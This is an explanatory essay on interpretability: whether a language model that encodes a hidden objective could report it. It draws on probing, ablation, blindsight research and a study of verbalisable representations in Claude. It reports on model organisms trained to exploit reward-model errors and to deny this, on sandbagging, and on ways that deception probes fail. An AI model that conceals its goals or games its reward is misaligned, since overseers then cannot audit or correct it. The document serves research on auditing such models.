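# Whether a language model that encodes an objective could also report it

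## What it means to encode an objective and to be able to report it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. To do this, it computes a huge number of intermediate values. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those values represent.

A language model sometimes denies having a goal even though researchers trained it to pursue that goal and found a trace of it in the model's internal numbers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built one such model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It exploits errors in the system that scores its answers during training, and it generally does not admit this when asked.

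A denial like this can happen in two ways. In the first, concealment, information about the goal reaches the circuits that produce the model's answers, but the model denies the goal anyway. In the second, inability, the information stays in parts of the model that shape its behaviour but have no connection to what it says about itself. The difference matters when checking a model by asking it questions, because training for honesty might cure concealment, but even an honest model can report only information that reaches its answers. In *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors from the British government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) think it likely that one could train a model that has undesired goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest.

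### Reading a model's internals and changing them

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each piece of text. That list is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, describe the running total as a channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Its name is the residual stream. After layer ℓ it holds

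h_ℓ = h_0 + (what layer 1 added) + … + (what layer ℓ added),

where h_0 is the initial representation of the text. Later layers can therefore read what earlier layers wrote. The reverse is impossible. Layer 20 has no access to what layer 30 writes, unless the model puts it into words and then reads its own words back.

At the top of the stack, a final matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the choice of token. If the model is choosing between "yes" and "no", and the logit for "yes" is higher by x, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−x), which is 50% at x = 0, 73% at x = 1 and 5% at x = −3. When someone asks a model about its own goal or conduct, the self-report logit is the logit of the admitting reply minus that of the denying one. It holds more information than the reply itself, since a model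 at −1 and a model at −6 will both usually output the denial.

Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to find out what an activation contains. They collect texts for which they already know whether the objective is present, record the activations, and fit a weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high when the objective is present and low when it is absent. If the probe then sorts new texts correctly, the objective is decodable.

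Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. They learn a large dictionary of directions in activation space, called features, chosen so that any activation is approximately a sum of just a few of them. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and many features represent a single recognisable concept.

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs and observe the effect on its behaviour. A common choice of direction is the difference between the average activation when the model does one thing and the average when it does another. In ablation, they replace the activation h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes only the part of h lying along a direction w. If behaviour changes, something along that direction was affecting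 it, but much less follows if nothing changes because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in a second place and use it from there.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) changes a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training. Researchers add the product of two thin matrices to the original weight matrix and train only those two, keeping the original values unchanged. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, they train about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million, and they can remove the adapter afterwards.

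Researchers lack confirmed examples of highly capable models lying about goals they acquired by themselves. To test all of these methods, they therefore make model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. One of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when the user asks, it says that it has no information about the user's gender.

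Studies in this literature often report two measures of success, AUROC and balanced accuracy. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a lie, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Balanced accuracy requires a threshold. It is the average of the share of positives the detector flags and the share of negatives it doesn't flag, so a detector that calls every answer honest scores 0.5 however rare lies are. The two measures can differ widely. When Cooney and colleagues tried an existing deception probe on their organisms, it had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The probe tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary conversations, barely separated them.

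### Decodable, used, believed, reportable

If a probe can detect without error whether an objective is present, the objective is decodable. Three further claims each need their own evidence: that the model uses the objective, that it represents the objective as its own when asked, and that it could report it.

Decoding an objective from a model's activations is some evidence that the model could use that information. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, distinguishes between an activation carrying information and the model being able to exploit it, and treats probing as a simple test of both. This is reasonable because the components of a layer begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, as a linear probe does, so a later layer could extract whatever a linear probe can. But a successful probe doesn't show that any later layer does so. In *Probing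 the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that models learn to encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. A probe can also detect something that accompanies the objective, such as its subject matter, instead of the objective itself. For example, a model reading about chocolate will encode chocolate in its activations whether or not it has the objective of putting chocolate into every recipe.

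Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including ones it did not encounter in training. This definition does not require the model to represent the objective anywhere. A model could therefore have an objective even if no single direction in its activations represents it, so a probe that found nothing would not show that the model lacks the objective.

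In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model uses to answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Google, to judge factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe on its activations separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The team then decomposed the activations into 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them in two ways, by how closely each feature lined up with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in each feature. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

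Ablation showed that the mismatch mattered. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%, although the probe-only features moved the probe's own reading about five times as far as the shared ones did. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the probe was picking up something the model used, mixed with a good deal that hardly affected the answer. Ablation did not make the model honest, since in one run 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts. These results come from one model, one layer and one task, so the percentages may well not carry over to hidden goals, but it remains true there that only an intervention can show whether the model uses what a probe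 detects.

The third claim concerns belief, and a model can act on an objective without representing it as its own. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. They give the example of a model that researchers have fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model might be lying, it might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting anything false. The same possibilities arise when a model denies having an objective, and in the reflex case there may be no fact about what the model "really" thinks.

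An objective is reportable if it can affect the model's answer when someone asks about it. A "yes" alone does not show this, because the model may be confabulating. Barez and colleagues list this first among the ways self-explanations fail: the model gives a plausible account, of the sort people give, that does not reflect its actual computation. An admission counts as a report only if the model would have answered differently without the objective.

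### Four senses of "could report"

Whether a model could report its objective depends on what one is allowed to change. On the strictest reading, the unchanged model must admit the objective when asked directly. A model with a hidden objective fails this test almost by definition, since "hidden" means that it denies the objective when asked.

A more generous reading counts a model as able to report its objective if rewording the question, without changing the model, gets it to do so. The clearest numbers come from experiments on a different kind of self-report, in which researchers inject a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. The weights were the same both times, so the model already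 had a capacity that it didn't use when asked the plain question. However, the new wording may supply the answer. Cooney and colleagues raise this concern about prefills, where the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply. An opening such as "The answer is" arguably leaves the model's beliefs alone, but one that contains part of the answer may alter them.

The objective may instead become reportable after a small change to the model. Researchers ask the same question but delete a direction or switch off a component, without showing the model any examples of the right answer. This can work only if something in the model was suppressing the report. Injection experiments suggest that such suppression can happen. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a middle layer to see which words it already favours, and found that signs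 of detection build up in the middle layers and then drop sharply in the last few. The paper offers three explanations, none of which it tested directly: later training may have penalised unusual claims about oneself, such claims may be improbable continuations of ordinary text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on "no".

In the fourth sense, the model can report the objective only after training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests what that training might have to accomplish. The paper lightly fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on randomly generated preferences for 100 characters, then compared the preferences the model acted on with those it reported. Late in training, performance on the task rose only modestly, to 0.92, while the faithfulness of the reports rose sharply, to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe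 itself. When the adapter was removed layer by layer, the later, faithful version of the model responded to the removals five or six layers earlier in the stack than the unfaithful one. The paper suggests that faithful report depends on the preference representations moving to the right place. This fits the structure of the residual stream, which carries information only from earlier layers to later ones, so a representation that forms late can't reach the earlier layers that might have put it into words.

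Low-rank adapters sit awkwardly between the last two senses. They are small, and they are also the product of training.

### A toy model

The difference between inability and concealment can be defined exactly in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the model has one internal quantity, g, which is 2 when the objective is present and 0 when it is absent, so a probe on g is always right. Suppose also that the logit for acting on the objective is 1.5g − 1. The logit is then 2 when the objective is present, which gives an 88% probability of acting on it, and −1 when it is absent, which gives 27%. Setting g to zero when the objective is present lowers the probability from 88% to 27%, so the objective is used as well as decodable.

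Suppose the model is asked whether it has the objective, and its answer could be computed in either of two ways. In the first, no path connects g to the answer, so the admission logit is −3 whatever g is, and the model says no by default. In the second, a path from g adds 2g to the logit, but training has added a suppressor that contributes −2g. The admission logit is −3 + 2g − 2g, which is again −3.

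| Wiring | Objective | Acts on it | Admits it | Admits it once the suppressor is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route to speech | absent | 27% | 5% | 5% (nothing to remove) |
| No route to speech | present | 88% | 5% | 5% (nothing to remove) |
| Route and suppressor | absent | 27% | 5% | 5% |
| Route and suppressor | present | 88% | 5% | 73% |

The two wirings give the same results in every column but the last. The probe decodes the objective perfectly in both. Asking the question a thousand times yields about 50 admissions from either model, whether or not the objective is present. Ablating g proves that the model uses the objective, but in both models it changes only the action and not the denial. So even with proof of use, decoding plus denial doesn't show whether the model is unable to report the objective or is concealing it. Intervening on the path to speech can show this. Removing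 the suppressor raises the second model's admission logit to −3 + 4 = 1 when the objective is present, so the model admits the objective 73% of the time. If the suppressor operates only on direct questions about goals, an indirect question will have the same effect. In a real model, nobody knows beforehand where a suppressor would be, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

The rows with the objective absent serve as controls. An intervention that added 4 to the admission logit would bring every row to 73%, including those for models with nothing to admit. Similarly, in the injection experiments of *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the injection shifted the model's answers to all yes/no questions, regardless of content, and this shift explained all of its apparent success at detecting injected concepts. Any claim to have released a suppressed report therefore needs both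 control questions and control models that lack the objective.

Training a model to report its objective can also obscure whether it could already do so. An adapter that learns to add 2g to the admission logit brings the logit to 1 in both models when the objective is present. The admissions look the same, even though the adapter has cancelled the suppressor in one model and built a route that did not exist before in the other. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) presents a method close to this. It extracts a direction for the hidden behaviour by contrasting the model's activations on its own training data with those on neutral data, then trains an adapter to align the activations behind the model's self-report with that direction. The method does not assume that the model knew about the behaviour. That is acceptable for an auditor who only wants to learn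 what the behaviour is, but a successful report does not show whether the model was unable to report the behaviour before the adapter was trained or was concealing it.

The toy model includes nothing that corresponds to the third claim, about belief. The suppressor is a subtraction, and a model can conceal an objective in this sense without believing it has the objective or intending to deceive. Representing belief would require adding another quantity, standing for something like "this goal is mine", and checking whether it is active when the model denies having the objective.

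An exact cancellation is also unlikely in practice. Suppose the suppressor contributes −1.5g. The admission logit is then −3 + 4 − 3 = −2 with the objective present, against −3 with it absent. The model still denies the objective 88% of the time, but the objective is detectable from the higher logit. Such traces do occur. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares false denials of a model's own goal with honest answers about goals it did not have, across eight model organisms with hidden goals. On a follow-up question about whether the model had responded truthfully, the self-report logit separated the two with a median AUROC of 0.91. Part of that separation could come from the questions, since the false and honest answers concern different goals. Even a genuine trace shows only that some information gets through, not that anything holds the rest back. A weak route of 0.5g with no suppressor would also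 give −2. Removing the suppressor would again distinguish the two models, because the first model's logit would rise to 1 and the second model would have nothing to remove.

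## Earlier cases of decoding without report or without use

Decades ago, scientists studying human vision found that a person's brain can hold information that the person cannot report. In a related result, researchers working on early language models later found that a probe could recover a property that the model did not need for its task.

### Blindsight

Most of the signal from the eyes enters the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1. People who lose part of V1 say that they are blind in the matching part of their visual field. In the 1970s, researchers tested some of these patients with methods designed for animals, which require a choice but not a description, and the patients often chose correctly. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996), a review of the research that followed, reports that the patients kept saying they were blind there and "just guessing". Signals that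 bypass V1 probably guided their choices, since the retina projects to ten different targets in the brain.

*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early tests of a patient, D.B., who appeared to know more or less depending on how he answered. When the experimenters asked him to move his eyes to where a light had flashed, his eye movements matched its position only weakly, but when he pointed with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

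G.Y., a patient who had lost most of his left V1 in a road accident at age eight, took part in a test that measured use and report on the same trial. A spot moved across his blind field. He used two keys to indicate its direction, guessing if necessary, and two others to indicate whether he had any experience of the spot, however slight. As the experimenters lowered the contrast, the share of trials on which he reported an experience fell sharply, but he still got the direction right on most trials.

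G.Y. could also name the colours of lights in his blind field, although he had no experience of colour there. Information about the colour therefore affected what he said, but he could not truthfully say that he saw it. A language model might similarly pick out its objective from a list when forced to choose, without representing that objective as its own.

Some researchers doubt that blindsight is unconscious. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) reproduced the usual findings in a patient called GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR had conscious but severely degraded vision. If that is true of blindsight in general, patients say "no" partly because their experience is too faint to call seeing. Weiskrantz replies to an older form of this objection by arguing that researchers can shift a patient's threshold for saying "yes" without changing how well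 the patient detects a light. The dispute matters less for reportability than for theories of consciousness, because on either view patients' answers to "do you see anything?" leave out information that their forced choices reveal.

A failed test is weak evidence that the information is absent. Only a minority of patients with V1 damage have shown blindsight, and the result can depend on the details of the test. The patient G.Y. performed at chance when detecting a patch of light well suited to normal vision, but almost perfectly when the patch appeared and faded slightly more abruptly.

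### Decoding stripes that people could not see

In blindsight, the information at least guides a guess. Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, found information about a pattern's tilt in healthy people's brains that apparently did not help them guess the tilt. They showed four people a grating, a pattern of stripes, tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. For 15 seconds, 17-millisecond flashes of the grating alternated with 167-millisecond flashes of another pattern that masked it. Each person then pressed a button to say which way the grating had tilted. They were right 50.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

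Meanwhile, functional MRI recorded their brain activity by measuring changes in blood flow and oxygen in cubes of tissue 3 millimetres across. Regions of V1 that respond most to similar tilts lie only about half a millimetre apart, with neurons that respond most to other tilts in between. Every cube therefore contains a mixture, but many cubes respond slightly more to one tilt than to the other. Haynes and Rees trained a classifier on the 100 cubes in V1 that responded most strongly and tested it on trials left out of its training. It identified the tilt from a single brain image about 57% of the time, and it beat chance for each of the four people. In a separate experiment with clearly visible gratings, accuracy was about 80%.

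An accuracy of 57% is low, but the classifier used only one image, while each person had the full 15 seconds. The human score, based on four people making 90 judgements each, has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a slight ability to see the tilt.

The brain may still use the invisible tilt. Haynes and Rees cite earlier experiments in which stripes too fine to see altered how people perceived later stripes. But the result suggests that the information stops at V1, because the classifier could not reliably identify the invisible tilt from V2 and V3, the next visual areas. After a correction for guessing, its accuracy on invisible gratings was 28% of its accuracy on visible ones in V1, but only 4 to 5% in V2 and V3. This pattern resembles the toy model with no route to speech, although Haynes and Rees could not rule out a weak signal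 in the later areas.

Recordings from electrodes inside the brain point to a similar division in time. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of such recordings, describes a study in which the earliest responses to written words occurred whether or not a mask hid the word. From about 200 milliseconds onwards, responses at the same electrodes were stronger when the word was unmasked.

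Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, asked which decodable patterns go with correct answers. People categorised objects in a scanner, and the team compared correct and incorrect trials. The category could be decoded from early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field, and from the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to the shapes of objects. The pattern was stronger on correct trials only in the lateral occipital complex.

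This comparison is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a lapse of attention could both blur the pattern and cause the error. It also does not show that the early pattern is useless, since most of what the later region receives has passed through the early areas. The finding may also depend on the task. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* looked at finer differences between shapes and found the link to perception in a part of the lateral occipital complex where Williams and colleagues had found no link to performance.

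### Access consciousness and subdoxastic states

In the 1990s, the philosopher Ned Block introduced the term access consciousness for one sense of "conscious". A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block separates this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be in the state. The content need only be available for these uses, so a state can be access-conscious even if the person never reports it. Influencing behaviour is not enough, however. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, reports that people with blindsight can reach appropriately for objects in the blind field and walk around obstacles without being told to. The information controls those movements, but the person cannot use it in planning or mention it.

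In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache define access consciousness as availability to report, reasoning and flexible control. They treat the ability to put a thought into words as a key sign of it. Researchers have since applied this criterion to a model's J-space.

Stephen Stich had described the opposite case in the 1970s. A subdoxastic state holds information and helps to produce beliefs but is not itself a belief. The standard example is a native speaker who immediately hears that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't state the rule it breaks. On many theories, an internal representation of that rule produces the judgement. Stich distinguished such states from beliefs because the person has no conscious access to them and they are largely cut off from inference. For example, a linguist may believe that if English has a certain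 rule, her rival's theory is false. Her brain may apply that rule whenever she speaks, but she will not conclude from this that her rival is wrong.

The two concepts correspond fairly well to concealment and inability. A concealed objective meets at least the part of Block's definition that concerns speech, while an objective the model cannot report is closer to a subdoxastic state. Stich's second mark, isolation, also suggests a test that does not involve asking about the objective. Researchers could give a model a fact that matters only to a system with that objective, then see whether the model draws the conclusion while reasoning about something else. If it did, and a control model without the objective did not, that would be evidence against isolation.

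### Probes that learn meaningless labels

Research on language models began with a more basic doubt about whether a successful probe reveals anything in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech such as noun and adjective. They then randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. Because these tags don't reflect any fact about English, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag.

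Some probes did this very well. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Selectivity was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe, although their accuracy on the real tags was nearly the same. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6% and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Comparing layers by selectivity could also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made individual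 words easier to recognise.

High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeded by memorising, but low selectivity does not show that the property is missing from the activations. Barez and colleagues write that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe used the property or something spurious. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the control task unnatural. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solver only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control tasks ranked its own method as the least selective of those it compared, while its other tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed for a random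 task, which is false when an activation identifies the word.

A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other. The corresponding control for a hidden-objective probe would shuffle labels among texts on the same subject. Even a probe that passed would show only that the objective is decodable, because these controls don't test the model's behaviour.

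### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing the property and checking whether the model's predictions got worse. They worked with BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. To erase a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until a probe could do no better than always giving the most common answer. Deleting directions does damage regardless of what they represent, so the team also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

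Before any removal, BERT predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time. Accuracy was this high because the word was visible in the input in this version of the test.

| Property | Probe accuracy (always giving commonest answer) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
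| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily decode phrase boundaries, yet removing this information made the model's predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal harmed predictions, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

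In the top row, removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 percentage points, but random deletion on the same scale lowered it by 82, so most of the drop came from deleting nearly everything. When Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back to the model explicitly and retrained its final step, accuracy returned to above 92% for both part-of-speech properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the procedure had also removed other information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues later reduced this problem with a formula that blocks every linear probe for a concept while changing the activations as little as possible.

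Amnesic probing can show that a model does not use the linear form of a property for one task, from one layer onwards. The model might still use a nonlinear form, or might have used the property in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries. The result can also change with the task. When the team hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than random deletion did. Similarly, a hidden objective might make no difference to a model's predictions on ordinary text but a large difference when the model can act on it.

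### Probes that read the evidence in the text

More recent probes look for misbehaviour instead of grammar, but they too can take a shortcut, by detecting text in the model's instructions or written reasoning that reveals the misbehaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers filtered out the revealing text, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. They also trained model organisms that behaved in these ways without mentioning it. On these, the bias probe scored 0.58, against 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, against 0.89. The sandbagging probe was therefore close to guessing on the kind of model where an auditor would most need it.

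*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests, from an AUROC of 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed, and concludes that the probes relied on surface vocabulary. But a probe with no information left would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe rated the harmless request as more suspicious in over 90% of malicious-harmless pairs, so removing the words may have introduced a misleading pattern.

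These results concern particular probes and do not set a limit on what activations contain. The probes in *Telling FIBS*, trained on a much larger collection of falsehoods, can distinguish a lying denial from an honest one when the visible text has the same structure. Still, the leakage results mean that a high score is weak evidence of a decodable objective unless the researchers have removed or matched the text that could reveal it.

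### Why a model's denial is harder to interpret

Researchers normally take a blindsight patient's denial of seeing as sincere. Weiskrantz discusses four rival explanations, none of which is lying: light straying into the healthy part of the visual field, poor control of eye movements, a high threshold for reporting that something was seen, and surviving islands of V1. The injury gives an independent reason to expect that visual information will not reach the patient's reports, and nobody has trained the patient to say "I see nothing".

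A language model may deny an objective because someone trained it to. Its denial is then better evidence about its training than about what information reaches its answers, and the model has no injury that could separately explain the denial. A forced choice is also less informative in this case. Haynes and Rees describe chance performance on a forced choice as the only widely accepted way to establish that a person did not consciously see something. But a model trained to hide its objective could pick at random and score 50%, the same as a model unable to report it. A score reliably below 50% would be more informative, as long as the options were balanced and a control model without the objective scored 50%. To avoid the right answer that consistently, a model needs information about the objective in the circuits that produce its answers.

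## Which representations inside Claude can reach speech

Researchers need to know which of a model's activations feed its answers before they can tell whether it is concealing an objective or is unable to report it. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a method for finding these activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude's activations that dispose it to say particular words, then tested whether its reports depend on those directions. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

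The team started from global workspace theory, an account of how some of the information in a brain becomes available for report. In the 1980s Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or keeping the body upright, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, note that the broadcast reaches the processors for speech, which explains why people can report what the workspace contains. Information that never enters the workspace can still guide behaviour, as visual information does in blindsight.

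### The Jacobian lens

Take the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and add a small change δ to it. The later layers carry the change forward, so the final-layer activation shifts too, at position t and at the positions after it. If δ is small, the shift at position t′ is approximately

Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ.

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in the final activation changes with each number in the earlier activation. Multiplying the shift in the final activation by the model's final matrix, W_U, gives the approximate effect of δ on every logit.

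A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with whatever the concept is doing in that prompt. Suppose a direction represents spiders. If the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening the direction may mostly raise the score of "8". With invented numbers, say it raises "8" by 2 in one prompt out of fifty and raises "spider" by 0.5 in half of them. The average effects are then 0.04 and 0.25, so the average picks out the word for the concept even though the leg question alone would have suggested "8". Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and within each passage over every position t and every position t′ from t onwards:

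J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Later positions are included because a model may hold a concept well before it has any occasion to say it. Applying the lens to an activation means replacing all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words the activation makes the model more likely to say, on average across contexts. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the older logit lens, which does poorly in earlier layers because it assumes every layer represents a concept in the same way.

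The list is mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers, and it predicts the next token in the last few. In between, it often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" appeared in the list partway through the layers and "seven" appeared in later layers, although Claude wrote only the sentence.

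### The J-space

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, namely the matching row of W_U J_ℓ. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some combination of J-lens vectors can produce practically any activation. To get a meaningful restriction, Gurnee and colleagues limit how many vectors may take part. An activation lies in the J-space if it equals

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0,

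for some choice of k J-lens vectors, where k is usually at most 25. They settled on 25 because about that many vectors are active at once in the middle layers, beyond what random directions would give. For any other activation, the nearest point in the J-space is its J-space part, and the difference between the two is the rest.

The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. It holds fewer than 25 separate ideas, since many of the active words are near-synonyms. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

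### Which part of a concept drives the report

In the simplest experiment, the team asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. The team swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activations and left everything else unchanged. Claude then said it had thought of rugby. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that if the J-space merely recorded a decision made elsewhere, like a scoreboard, editing it would not have changed the answer.

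This shows that the J-space can drive a report, but other parts of the activation might do so equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept in two. They recorded Claude's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and approximated the result with 16 J-lens vectors. This approximation, the J-space part, contained only 6–7% of the variance. When the team repeated the swaps with the J-space parts, the new item reached Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% when they swapped the J-lens vectors themselves. When they swapped the remainder, which contained about 93% of the variance, the new item reached the top five in 5% of trials.

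The team scaled all these changes to the same size, which favours the J-space part. That part has 6.5% of the variance, and variance is proportional to the square of length, so it is naturally about a quarter as long as the rest. Equal scaling enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The 59% and 5% therefore measure how strongly equal-sized changes to each part affect the report, and may exaggerate the difference between what the two parts contribute without intervention.

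Even the 5% might have come through the J-space, if later layers computed the concept from the rest and wrote it there. To test this, the team repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every position and layer. The effect fell to zero, but some of that drop comes from the method itself. In the last layers, a word's J-lens vector nearly coincides with the direction that sets its logit, so fixing the coordinate there keeps the logit down whatever route the information took.

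### Injected thoughts

A second test of report uses concept injection, following a protocol that Jack Lindsey, who supervised the J-space project, developed earlier. Researchers tell the model that they may have implanted a thought, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The concept appears nowhere in the text, so the model can name it reliably only by drawing on its activations.

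Gurnee and colleagues injected J-lens vectors while Claude was reading the question. They wrote the start of Claude's reply, which said that it had detected a thought, and left Claude to name the thought. Because Claude had to produce the right word, a general shift towards answering "yes" can't explain its success. But since the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the test can't show that Claude would have noticed the injection on its own.

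When nothing was injected, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", a confabulation. But "elephant" was already high on the lens's list at an earlier point in the question, so the team suspected that Claude takes its answer from the J-space at earlier positions. Injecting "lightning" there made Claude say that the thought was about lightning, but didn't make it say the word any sooner. Claude named the injected concept in most trials. The team also split the concept vectors into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part worked nearly as well as J-lens vectors, while the rest produced few reports even at several times the strength, so scaling the two parts equally can't explain the whole difference between them.

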